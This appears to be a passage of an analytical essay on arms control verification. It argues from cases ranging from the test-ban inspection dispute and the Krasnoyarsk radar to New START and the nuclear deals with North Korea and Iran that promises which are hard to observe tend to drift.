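Limits on space weapons became harder to verify as the technology developed. In the 1960s American intelligence could easily tell a scientific satellite from an orbiting bomb, and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty banned the bombs without providing for verification. By the late 1970s a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and both armed forces and private firms relied on satellites for everyday work. Three attempts to restrict anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet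 negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons, and the Americans could find no way to prove that it was harmless. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify and that inspections could disclose too much.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, since the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But nuclear technology has few uses and is separate from most other military activity. In 1967, West German officials worried that inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their reactors, but not that the inspectors would learn about the army.

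The test has limits. Vaynman and Volpe coded the cases themselves, as high or low on each property, and the most favourable group has only two cases. The predictions for the two middle groups are loose enough to fit both success and failure. Vaynman and Volpe count five cases as neutral, including hypersonic vehicles, where other factors made an agreement unattractive, and torpedoes, which victors restricted in defeated countries. They claim only that the two properties matter when all else is equal, and leave aside the balance of power and domestic politics.

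Vaynman and Volpe's explanation also competes with Coe and Vaynman's in one important case. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in the 1960s, but an agreement followed in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites. Vaynman and Volpe credit the Soviet Union's move of its missiles into underground silos, which meant they no longer looked like rockets for launching satellites. Both changes made the missiles easier to observe, so the case supports the view that observability matters but doesn't show which change mattered more.

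The ban on biological weapons is the exception in the dead zone, though Vaynman and Volpe say it fits their theory because its verification problems left it badly flawed. The ban also matters for the claim about drift, because it shows that states sometimes sign promises they can't check. Vaynman and Volpe expect artificial intelligence to fall in the dead zone too, and suggest restricting what states do with such technologies, which other states can observe, instead of what they possess.

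### Better sensors can make matters worse

Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, argues that whether better monitoring technology makes agreements easier depends on where the sensor is. If State B can watch from outside State A's borders, an improved sensor helps, because State B would spy with it anyway, so a treaty adds no new risk. Small, cheap satellites are her main example.

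If State A has to let a sensor in, however, it needs to know what the device can record and be able to check what it did record, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. A fixed camera with a known resolution offers a good deal of this control. A human inspector offers less, because State A cannot take away what she remembers. A swarm of drones offers very little, because it could change course to look at something else, and State B could prove otherwise only by revealing how its drones work. Software that combines data from many sources has a similar effect, because State A cannot tell which harmless-looking details will reveal something sensitive. In the numerical example, such a sensor would raise τ, but it would also increase the military advantage that each extra 0.1 of detection gives State B. This could rule out a deal that was possible with a cruder device.

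Except for satellites, the tools Vaynman discusses have not yet been used in arms control, so she is forecasting how governments would react to them. A dispute over the Open Skies Treaty, which let members fly observation aircraft over one another's territory, gives her forecast some support. The aircraft followed observable routes with agreed sensors, yet American critics complained that Russia was using the flights to study critical infrastructure. The United States withdrew in 2020.

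### Three inspections or seven

Governments that accept inspections in principle still have to agree on how many to allow. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1958. Experts from both sides concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90 per cent of underground explosions down to five kilotons (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). But instruments could not always tell a small explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

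In the early 1960s the United States usually proposed 20 visits a year on Soviet territory, based on sampling 20 per cent of the unidentified tremors there, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. If inspectors chose among them at random and every visit gave a clear answer, the chances of catching a cheat would be roughly as follows.

| Visits a year | One secret test | At least one of ten secret tests |
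|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20% | 90% |
| 7 | 7% | 53% |
| 3 | 3% | 27% |

Real inspectors would do better by picking the most suspicious tremors, and better seismology would leave fewer to pick from. But the arithmetic doesn't determine how many visits are enough. A government has to decide how large a risk of missed tests it can tolerate. A 2026 article in War on the Rocks described both sides' final numbers in the dispute as political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept.

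The number of visits each side would accept shifted, as political judgements do. According to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*, Moscow offered three in August 1960, withdrew the offer in November 1961, and was again talking of two or three in February 1963, when Washington came down to seven. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. In April, a press report archived by Papers Past, *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, described a Western proposal believed to be for 30 visits over seven years, or slightly more than four a year. Part of the dispute was a misunderstanding. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials left informal talks with the American negotiator, held without an interpreter, believing that he would accept two to four visits, but he insisted that he had said eight to ten.

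The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, often said that more than three visits would amount to spying. Kennedy wrote to him that he was not sure he fully understood this objection. Khrushchev later explained in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. The British Admiralty had feared the same thing thirty years earlier. Khrushchev was also right to suspect a second purpose, since Eisenhower had valued inspection partly as a way of opening up Soviet society. In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three visits. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left underground tests legal. States therefore never took on the obligation that was hardest to observe, so they could not drift from it. This is one reason why the promises in existing treaties are not a random sample of those that states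 have considered.

### Spies or senators?

Kennedy also had opponents at home. Senate Republicans demanded an ironclad inspection system, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, wanted to continue testing to stay ahead. An older school of scholars, including Nancy Gallagher and Allan Krass, regards such domestic politics as the main obstacle to arms control. In *The Politics of Verification* (1999), Gallagher studied test ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton and found that American assumptions about verification shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement. On this view, the question of how much verification is enough has no technical answer, and a treaty's opponents can always ask for more.

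Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic politics causes trouble only because the trade-off is usually severe. If inspections exposed no secrets, each government could allow enough of them to satisfy the other side's hawks. This argument holds for the senators if they sincerely feared cheating, but not for the Joint Chiefs, who would have lost their tests even under a perfectly verified ban. Coe and Vaynman argue that people who want superiority should still prefer the cheapest way to get it, but the Chiefs believed that superiority required testing, so they had no cheaper way to get it.

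*Working with the Adversary* (2023), a study by the American research organisation CNA, lists technical uncertainty, domestic pressure to resume testing and the contest for world opinion as the problems in the early talks, without ranking them. Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger role. According to New Books Network's summary of her book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political change at home, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. The Joint Chiefs approved the limited treaty of 1963 on condition that the White House met their demands on nuclear testing and expanded the country's own means of monitoring.

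## What do the American agreements with Moscow show?

Between 1972 and 2010, Washington and Moscow made each other many promises about nuclear weapons. Some were easy to observe and others nearly impossible, which makes it possible to compare them within the same pair of countries, though leaders and motives changed over those decades.

| Obligation | How the other side could check it | How long a breach took to surface |
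|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972: freeze the number of missile launchers | Satellites | Moscow admitted in 1976 that it was dismantling old silos late |
| ABM Treaty, 1972: build new early-warning radars only at the edge of the country, facing outward | Satellites | One or two years after construction began |
| INF Treaty, 1987: give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspectors until 2001, then national technical means | About six years from the first alleged test flight to a public accusation |
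| New START, 2010: keep deployed warheads and launchers below fixed numbers | Satellites, data exchanges and, until 2020, inspectors | Washington knew at once when inspections stopped, but nobody has proved an excess of warheads |
| Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–92: withdraw and destroy many tactical warheads | Intelligence only | Still in dispute |

Much of the public evidence comes from one party, the US government, which has published reports on Moscow's compliance since 1984. Ford (2020) reviewed these reports in *Russian Arms Control Compliance* while serving as an assistant secretary of state. Moscow has denied many of the US charges and made several of its own.

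### Launchers and warheads

The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced two agreements in May 1972. One, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of long-range missile launchers, meaning underground silos and submarine tubes, for five years. The United States had 1,054 launchers on land and the Soviet Union about 1,600. Each side used satellites to count the other's launchers and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. A side could add submarine tubes if it dismantled old silos. In 1976 Moscow admitted that it had fallen behind with the dismantling, and it caught up within months.

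The launcher was a proxy, an observable quantity that a treaty limits in place of what the parties want to limit. Both governments worried more about warheads, and by 1972 one missile could carry several, each aimed at a different target. Satellite photographs could show a silo but not how many warheads were under the missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States had offered to ban multiple warheads if inspectors could check compliance, and Moscow had responded with a ban that included neither inspectors nor limits on testing. Neither side accepted the other's version, and the Interim Agreement set no limit on warheads.

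Both sides then put more warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union kept 308 silos for its heaviest missiles, most of which carried a single large warhead in 1972. By the mid-1980s, the missiles that replaced them carried up to ten each, so the same 308 silos could deliver about 3,000 warheads. The United States eventually had 550 silos holding Minuteman III missiles with three warheads each, or 1,650 warheads in all.

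This was not drift, because neither side had promised to limit warheads. It resembles the shifts of effort that Holmström and Milgrom studied, but the United States had begun deploying the Minuteman III in 1970, two years before the freeze. The agreement can at most have made an existing plan more attractive. SALT II, signed in 1979, partly closed the gap with a counting rule based on test flights, which are much easier to observe than the inside of a nose cone. If either side had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying them.

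### The Krasnoyarsk radar

The other agreement of May 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, restricted defences against long-range missiles so that neither side could strike first and then shield itself from retaliation. A state could build and store interceptor missiles in secret, but the large radars that tracked incoming warheads took the Soviet Union five to seven years to build and could not be hidden from satellites. The treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, where they could warn of an attack without doing much to defend the interior.

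The radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a study partly funded by the Pentagon, dates the decision to build it to 1979 and the start of construction to 1981 or 1982. American intelligence found it in July 1983, years before it could have worked. One of its two main buildings grew to 270 feet high and 500 feet long. American officials had expected to notice such a project almost immediately, but analysts had no particular reason to search that region.

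Moscow said the radar was for tracking satellites, a use the treaty did not restrict. It also accused the United States of breaking the same rule with new radars at Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England, neither of which is on the edge of American territory. Washington replied that it was modernising old radars that the treaty exempted. Moscow offered to stop building if the Americans did, then to remove the equipment but keep the buildings, then to turn the site into an international space centre. In September 1989 it agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, publicly called the radar a "clear violation". According to Ford, the American compliance report for 1991 recorded that dismantling had begun.

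American officials could see the radar but disagreed about its purpose. The CIA concluded in 1986 that its main task was to detect and track ballistic missiles, which would close a gap in Soviet early warning. Defense Department officials suspected that it would help direct a nationwide missile defence. Members of Congress who visited in 1987 thought it was an early-warning radar, badly suited to directing missile defence or tracking satellites. They argued that construction was at too early a stage to count as a violation.

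The case counts against the claim that observability keeps promises from drifting, because Soviet leaders could hardly have expected to hide the building. Former Soviet officials later said that the lawful alternative, near Norilsk in the far north, would have required expensive construction on permafrost. They knew that the Krasnoyarsk site broke the treaty, but expected Washington to treat the breach as a technicality. Iklé described this situation, in which a state expects to be caught and does not much mind.

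At first, that expectation was nearly right. President Reagan's government took no military measure aimed specifically at the radar. In March 1987 it declared that compliance with past agreements was an essential condition for new ones, yet nine months later it signed the INF Treaty. But it also insisted for six years that only dismantling the radar would be acceptable, and warned that a treaty on long-range weapons depended on it. Koch and colleagues think the Soviet Union eventually gave in because of this persistence and Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for better relations with the West. They concede that another Soviet government might have held out longer. Being easy to observe did not prevent the violation, but it gave American negotiators evidence they could cite throughout those six years.

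### A missile with a disputed range

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. By June 1991 the two sides had eliminated 2,692 of them, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American. Inspectors watched crews burn, crush and blow up the missiles, visited the bases that had housed them, and continuously monitored the gates of one factory in each country. Ford reports that the parties resolved all their early disputes, including one over Soviet missiles transferred to Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided.

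By the American account, Russia began secretly developing a new ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s and first flew it in 2008. Washington raised the matter with Moscow in May 2013 and made the accusation public in 2014. Russia went on to manufacture the missile and deploy several battalions of it. The United States suspended its obligations under the INF Treaty in February 2019 and withdrew that August.

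Range is much harder to establish than the existence of a silo, since a missile can fly a short distance on a test and a long one in war. The treaty did not restrict sea- and air-launched missiles, and it permitted long-range tests of them from a fixed launcher on land. In 2018 Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said that Russia had used this permission as cover, first flying the 9M729 well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each flight could have looked lawful on its own. Detecting the violation required showing that both flights involved the same missile, and the US government did not publish the intelligence behind that conclusion.

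Russia denied the charge. In January 2019 its defence ministry displayed a launcher and a missile canister near Moscow and said that the missile's maximum range was 480 km. American officials did not attend, because a static display would not reveal how far the missile could fly. Russia also complained that American launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. The United States said that the launchers lacked the necessary equipment. In August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a land-based launcher of the same family. The test did not prove that the base in Romania broke the treaty, but it showed that Russia's complaint was technically plausible.

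Stronger evidence about the missile's range emerged only when Russia used it in war. Reuters' *Exclusive-Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) quotes a senior Ukrainian official as saying Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine twice in 2022 and 23 times since August 2025. Ukrainian prosecutors later said one of these missiles had flown more than 1,200 km, according to The Jerusalem Post. Debris from that strike carried the missile's markings, but Kyiv Post's *Kyiv Says Russia Fired Treaty-Breaking Missile 23 Times* reports that analysts considered it consistent with a 9M729 but not definitive proof of one. As a party to the war, Ukraine has reasons to publicise such findings, and Russia could have altered the missile after 2019. If the findings are right, they support the American accusation, but they came 17 years after the first alleged test and six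 years after the treaty had ended.

The sequence fits the claim about drift, because Russia apparently complied while inspectors were there and tested a banned missile seven years after they left. Two facts weaken that reading. The treaty gave inspectors access to missile production plants only at one factory gate on each side, so longer inspections would not necessarily have found a cruise missile developed elsewhere. Russia's motives had also changed. Ford says that Russia saw its security as worsening and that, by 2004 at the latest, it openly wanted to end or revise the treaty.

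### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which came into force in February 2011, counted warheads directly. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, either on long-range missiles or attributed to bombers. It also limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and to 800 launchers and bombers in total. The parties exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other whenever a weapon moved or changed status. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notifications and carried out 328 inspections.

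Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The crew exposed its front section with the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could check the declared number without learning the warheads' design. This arrangement is called managed access.

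A small random sample can be quite effective at detecting extra warheads. Suppose one missile in ten carried an extra warhead, which would add about 50 warheads to a force the size of Russia's. Ten random picks in a year would have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one such missile, and thirty picks over three years would have a 96 per cent chance. The real chances were lower because some of the ten visits went to bomber bases. Even so, a state adding enough warheads to change the military balance would have run a large risk of being caught.

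Ford harshly criticizes most of Moscow's record but calls strategic arms a "success story". The American reports available to him in 2020 had consistently found Russia in compliance with New START, but since 2014 had also found it in violation of the INF Treaty. He argues that Moscow generally cheats more when relations with Washington are tense. That explains some of the changes between decades, but not why the same government kept one treaty while breaking the other. The treaties differed in how easily compliance could be observed, which could explain why.

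The two treaties' different records could also reflect how much each required Russia to give up. When New START came into force, Russia declared 1,537 deployed warheads and 521 deployed missiles and bombers, already below the treaty's limits on both. It had to give up little, whereas the INF Treaty denied it a weapon it wanted. Russia also complained about American compliance with New START. The United States had converted 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 bombers so that they would no longer count toward the limits, and Moscow said it could not confirm that the changes were irreversible. Washington maintained that it had followed the treaty's procedures.

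### Tactical warheads on trust

The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives involved no treaty, no exchange of declarations and no verification. In September 1991, weeks after a failed coup in Moscow, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads for its short-range ground-launched missiles. It would also remove tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use on or near a battlefield, from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev answered within days with similar promises. In January 1992 Boris Yeltsin, the president of newly independent Russia, confirmed and extended Gorbachev's promises. He said Russia would destroy a third of the navy's tactical warheads, half of those for air-defence missiles and half of those for tactical aircraft.

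The United States brought its ground-launched warheads home by mid-1992 and dismantled its last nuclear artillery shell in 2003. Foreign inspectors did not confirm this, but American budgets, congressional hearings and allied governments provided considerable public evidence. Russia said in the 2000s that it had cut its tactical arsenal by three-quarters and moved the remaining warheads to central storage. In 2004 an American official said that Russia had not kept all its promises. Russia replied that it had carried out nearly everything, and that the initiatives were acts of goodwill that created no legal obligation.

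The tactical arsenal clearly shrank a great deal, since estimates for 1991 typically ran to 15,000 warheads or more, but outsiders can't establish whether Russia made each of the fractional cuts Yeltsin promised, because they never knew the starting numbers. Even the present total is uncertain. topwar.ru's *Российский ядерный арсенал в 2026 году*, a Russian version of an annual survey by American researchers, cites a US intelligence range of 1,000 to 2,000 tactical warheads. The survey's own estimate had risen to about 1,794, mainly because the US military command responsible for nuclear weapons had published a new figure of up to 2,000, so the rise is little evidence of what Russia did that year.

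American forecasts have not done much better. In 2020 the command and part of the intelligence community predicted that Russia's stockpile would grow significantly over the next decade, driven by tactical weapons. The Federation of American Scientists, the research organisation behind the survey, has so far seen no public evidence of that growth. American suspicions may have been exaggerated, as they were over Iraq.

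Russia has openly drifted from one of the pledges, Gorbachev's 1991 promise to eliminate the nuclear warheads for land-based tactical missiles. In June 2022 Vladimir Putin said that the Iskander missiles Russia would send to Belarus could carry nuclear warheads, which is hard to reconcile with that promise. The United States is openly developing a nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse some of the steps Bush took at sea.

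The initiatives still count against a simple version of the claim that promises drift when they are hard to observe, because both sides made very large cuts that nobody could verify. But they had little reason to cheat in 1991, since many of the warheads were old and both governments feared losing control of them as the Soviet Union broke up. The Iskander missile suggests that the promise on missile warheads held less well once Russia's army had a use for them again.

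### After the inspectors left

New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its bases, arguing that Western visa and flight restrictions prevented its own inspectors from reaching American ones. Washington declared this a violation in January 2023. On 21 February Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty. He said it was absurd to let Americans into bases that Ukraine had attacked with Western help. The war had made the trade-off between transparency and security much worse for Russia, or had at least given Putin a good argument for suspension.

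The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025) reports that Russia then said it would stay within the numerical limits and keep announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, but would not take part in inspections, data notifications or consultative meetings. The United States called the suspension "legally invalid" because the treaty had no provision for it. In response, it withheld its own twice-yearly data but continued to announce launches.

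Silos, submarines and bombers remained visible from space, but the number of warheads on each missile again became very hard to observe. By early 2026 Russia had 128 Bulava missiles on its newer submarines, each able to carry up to six warheads. Together they would carry 384 warheads if each had three and 768 if each had six. The difference is about a quarter of the treaty's limit, and a satellite cannot detect it. For 2024, the State Department said it could no longer certify that Russia had kept to the warhead limit, though it did not believe Russia had exceeded it by much.

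The strongest evidence against the claim would be a state that behaves as before after monitoring collapses, and this case comes close. As far as anyone can tell, Russia did not load large numbers of extra warheads in the three years after the suspension. But the treaty was about to expire, and Russia already had nearly as many warheads deployed as the limit allowed. The evidence of restraint is also much weaker than it would have been with inspectors on the bases.

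New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered the previous September to observe its central limits for another year if the United States did the same. After the treaty expired, Russian officials said they would continue to observe the limits on that condition (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. In July, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva blamed Washington for the failure to extend the treaty, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026). Moscow also says that Washington never answered its offer, according to an October article in the Vietnamese newspaper Tuổi Trẻ (*Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm*).

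Neither side has publicly announced an increase beyond the old limits. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads of all types for its forces, slightly more than a year earlier, and say its modernisation programme faces further delays. In *Напоминание триады*, a report by the Russian radio station НСН, the Moscow researcher Dmitry Stefanovich says the United States will probably enlarge its arsenal but has not yet decided to.

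Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their statement contained no steps to limit arsenals and that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), the three set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply.

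## What do the nuclear deals with North Korea and Iran show?

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) already restricted the nuclear programmes of North Korea and Iran when they made their deals in 1994 and 2015. The treaty recognises only five states as nuclear powers. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material. The two deals added narrower promises, some much easier to check, and offered benefits in return. Neither deal was a ratified treaty, but both set out specific obligations for each side.

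### What the older treaty left unchecked

Until the 1990s the IAEA mostly inspected what states had declared. Iraq, a member of the NPT, passed these inspections regularly. In 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers found that its declarations, though largely correct, had left out a large programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Part of it was at Tuwaitha, a site the IAEA had been visiting for years.

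The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that its governing board approved in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Inspectors can visit more places, usually at 24 hours' notice, and take swabs. A few specks of enriched uranium can reveal an undeclared plant, but inspectors still need some idea of where to swab. The protocol is voluntary, and although more than 140 states have brought it into force, North Korea has not, and Iran has applied it only from 2003 to 2006 and from 2016 to 2021.

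The five recognised nuclear powers made a much vaguer promise. Article VI of the NPT obliges every member to "pursue negotiations in good faith" towards ending the arms race and towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no numbers or deadlines and gives inspectors no role. Other members can easily see whether talks are taking place, and they have rough estimates of most arsenals. But they can't settle whether the nuclear powers are in breach, because a government that proposes talks it expects to fail has arguably still negotiated. In 1996 the International Court of Justice said that states must also conclude the negotiations, but its opinion was advisory and set no deadline.

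The world's nuclear stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. The treaty's five nuclear powers cite this as proof of good faith. Many other members point to the thousands that remain, and to the new weapons all five are building, as proof of drift. Better monitoring would not resolve this dispute, since both sides accept roughly the same figures.

### North Korea's frozen reactors

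North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not admit inspectors until 1992. It reportedly declared about 90 grams of plutonium, from a single batch of damaged fuel, but the IAEA concluded that the country had extracted plutonium several times since 1989. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two suspicious sites and announced that it would leave the treaty. The crisis ended in October 1994 with the Agreed Framework between the United States and North Korea.

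| Who promised | Promise | How observable | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Freeze five plutonium facilities | Very: resident inspectors, seals, cameras, satellites | Kept for eight years, then ended openly |
| North Korea | Stay in the NPT and carry out a 1992 pledge with South Korea that ruled out enrichment | Hardly: centrifuges fit in an ordinary building | Secretly bought centrifuge equipment |
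| North Korea | Account for its past plutonium at a later stage | Poorly, and less each year as evidence aged | Never done |
| United States | Arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year | Very: tankers arrived or they didn't | Delivered in full but often late, until it stopped in 2002 |
| United States | Arrange two modern power reactors, with 2003 as the target date | Very: a building site in North Korea | First concrete in 2002, cancelled in 2006 |
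| Both | Move towards normal relations | Conduct was public, but the promise was vague | Some sanctions eased in 2000, no embassies opened |

The frozen facilities were a small reactor, a plant that extracted plutonium from its used fuel, a fuel factory and two larger, unfinished reactors. GAO's *Difficulties in Accomplishing IAEA's Activities in North Korea* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how the IAEA monitored them. The IAEA kept inspectors in the country, sealed equipment, ran video cameras, and checked unsealed areas with 20 minutes to an hour of notice. At the unfinished reactors, inspectors compared new photographs with ones taken at the start. The IAEA was confident that all operation and construction had stopped.

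The IAEA was less confident about parts of the freeze that were harder to observe. North Korea had to place components for the unfinished reactors under monitoring, wherever they were. It said it had made only half the graphite blocks for one reactor and none for the other, although an American defence secretary had expected both reactors to be finished by 1996. The IAEA could not rule out a hidden store of blocks. North Korea also refused to allow instruments on its tanks of liquid nuclear waste, which held evidence of how much plutonium it had made. It argued that the tanks concerned its past activities, and that the deal had put off questions about those until the new reactors were well advanced. That reading had some basis in the text, but the IAEA had warned since 1995 that it might never be able to verify North Korea's declaration without early agreement on preserving the evidence.

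The freeze greatly limited North Korea's plutonium production. The small reactor could make about 6 kg of plutonium a year (Nikitin, 2012, *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons*), so eight idle years prevented up to 48 kg, or about eight bombs' worth. The CIA estimated that the two larger reactors could have made about 275 kg a year, and North Korea never finished either. But the inspectors could not prevent a restart. North Korea expelled them at the end of 2002, announced in February that the small reactor was running, and said that it had extracted the plutonium from 8,000 stored fuel rods by June.

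### Two thousand centrifuges at Yongbyon

Plutonium production requires a reactor and a heavily shielded chemical plant. A centrifuge hall for enriching uranium is much easier to hide from satellites, so American intelligence had to track North Korea's purchases. Pakistan's president later wrote that A. Q. Khan, the scientist who sold his country's nuclear technology, had sent North Korea nearly two dozen centrifuges. In 2002 the CIA told Congress that North Korea had begun seeking large quantities of centrifuge materials in 2001.

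In 2002 American intelligence agencies had high confidence that North Korea was trying to acquire an enrichment capability. By 2007 all of them would say only that they had "at least moderate confidence" that the effort continued. Nikitin suggests that their confidence weakened because North Korea was buying less abroad, and imports are easier to detect than work inside the country. Some outside analysts wondered whether the original warning had been exaggerated.

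In November 2010 North Korea showed a group of American visitors an enrichment plant at its Yongbyon nuclear site. One of them was Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. He had expected a few small groups of machines, but *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (Hecker, 2010) describes what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges. When he visited the same building in February 2008, it was part of the fuel factory. North Korean officials had denied any enrichment on each of his six earlier trips. They now told him that construction had begun in April 2009, the month they expelled a team of inspectors. Nobody outside North Korea had detected the plant, although it stood in the middle of one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world. Hecker concluded that a second plant elsewhere would be difficult to find.

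North Korea therefore kept the promise that inspectors could check and evaded the one they could not, under the same government and while receiving the same oil. This is close to what the claim about drift predicts. North Korea may have enriched uranium as insurance in case the promised reactors never came, or because it never meant to give up nuclear weapons. Either motive would explain why it cheated, but not why it left Yongbyon's reactor idle at the same time. It may also have chosen centrifuges simply because Khan was selling them, in which case observability mattered less.

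### Oil, reactors and normal relations

The United States set up an international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to deliver the oil and build the reactors. According to GAO's *Status of Heavy Fuel Oil Delivered to North Korea* (1999), KEDO delivered within a tenth of one per cent of the promised 500,000 tonnes for each of 1996, 1997 and 1998. It met the October deadline only in 1996, and finished the next two years' deliveries three and four months late. North Korea complained, but the deliveries were late because KEDO was short of money. It depended on contributions that legislatures had to approve, and by 1997 it owed about $46 million to banks and oil suppliers.

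North Korea was allowed to use the oil only for heating and electricity. KEDO installed meters at the seven plants that burned it, but had no arrangements for monitoring oil in storage or in transit. American officials thought perhaps 5 per cent of the oil had gone to other uses.

The reactors were at least as visible as the oil, yet they fell years behind. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance* says that KEDO poured the first concrete in August 2002, and that the first reactor, due in 2003, was unlikely to run before 2008. It attributes the delays to strained relations, especially after North Korea fired a long-range missile in 1998. North Korea could see that the site was nearly empty, but it had few ways to respond short of restarting its own reactors and losing the oil. This is Iklé's problem with the roles reversed, since the weaker party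 detected the failure but could not punish the stronger one.

The promise of normal relations was harder to judge. Washington eased some sanctions in June 2000, almost six years after the deal, and its secretary of state visited Pyongyang that October. In January 2002 President George W. Bush included North Korea in an "axis of evil", and the North Korean government called this a breach. American officials replied that they had no intention of attacking. All of this happened in public, but the deal contained no test for deciding who was right.

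In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea about uranium enrichment. The officials said the North Koreans admitted to it, but North Korea then denied having done so. KEDO stopped the oil shipments in November, North Korea expelled the inspectors in December, and in January it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. John Bolton, an American official who had always disliked the Agreed Framework, later called the intelligence on enrichment "the hammer I had been looking for". Suspicion that North Korea had broken the promise that was hardest to observe led both sides to abandon promises they had largely been keeping. North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium from the fuel rods that had been frozen under the Agreed Framework.

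A second attempt failed over verification. Under a 2007 deal among six countries, North Korea disabled its plutonium facilities and blew up the reactor's cooling tower. By December 2008 the United States had delivered all 200,000 tonnes of oil it had promised in return (Congressional Research Service, 2008). But North Korea refused to let inspectors take samples, which could have shown how much plutonium it had really made. American staff had also found traces of highly enriched uranium on the papers in North Korea's declaration. North Korea expelled the monitors in April 2009.

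No inspector has worked in North Korea since. In an August 2026 report, the IAEA described a second enrichment plant at Yongbyon with room for up to 28 groups of centrifuges, according to The Star's *New nuclear facilities emerge* (2026). The IAEA relied on satellite images and on photographs in North Korean state media. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC that the country's known plants could now produce about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. The IAEA counts 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs, as roughly enough for one weapon, so a year's output would be enough for about 13. North Korea once denied enriching uranium but now publicizes it, presumably because it expects no serious penalty.

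### Counting Iran's uranium

Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China in July 2015, and it took effect in January 2016. The JCPOA relied far more on numerical limits than the Agreed Framework had.

| Who promised | Promise | How observable | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | Hold no more than 300 kg of uranium compound, enriched to no more than 3.67 per cent | Very: inspectors weighed and sampled it | Kept until July 2019, then exceeded openly |
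| Iran | Enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges, all at Natanz | Very: inspectors counted them | Kept until late 2019, then exceeded openly |
| Iran | Hold no more than 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors need | Very | Slightly exceeded twice in 2016 and corrected |
| Iran | Do no work on designing a nuclear weapon (Section T) | Hardly: computers and small explosive tests | No proven breach, and no routine checks |
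| United States and European Union | Lift listed sanctions | Very: published legal acts | Done in January 2016; the United States reimposed its own in 2018 |
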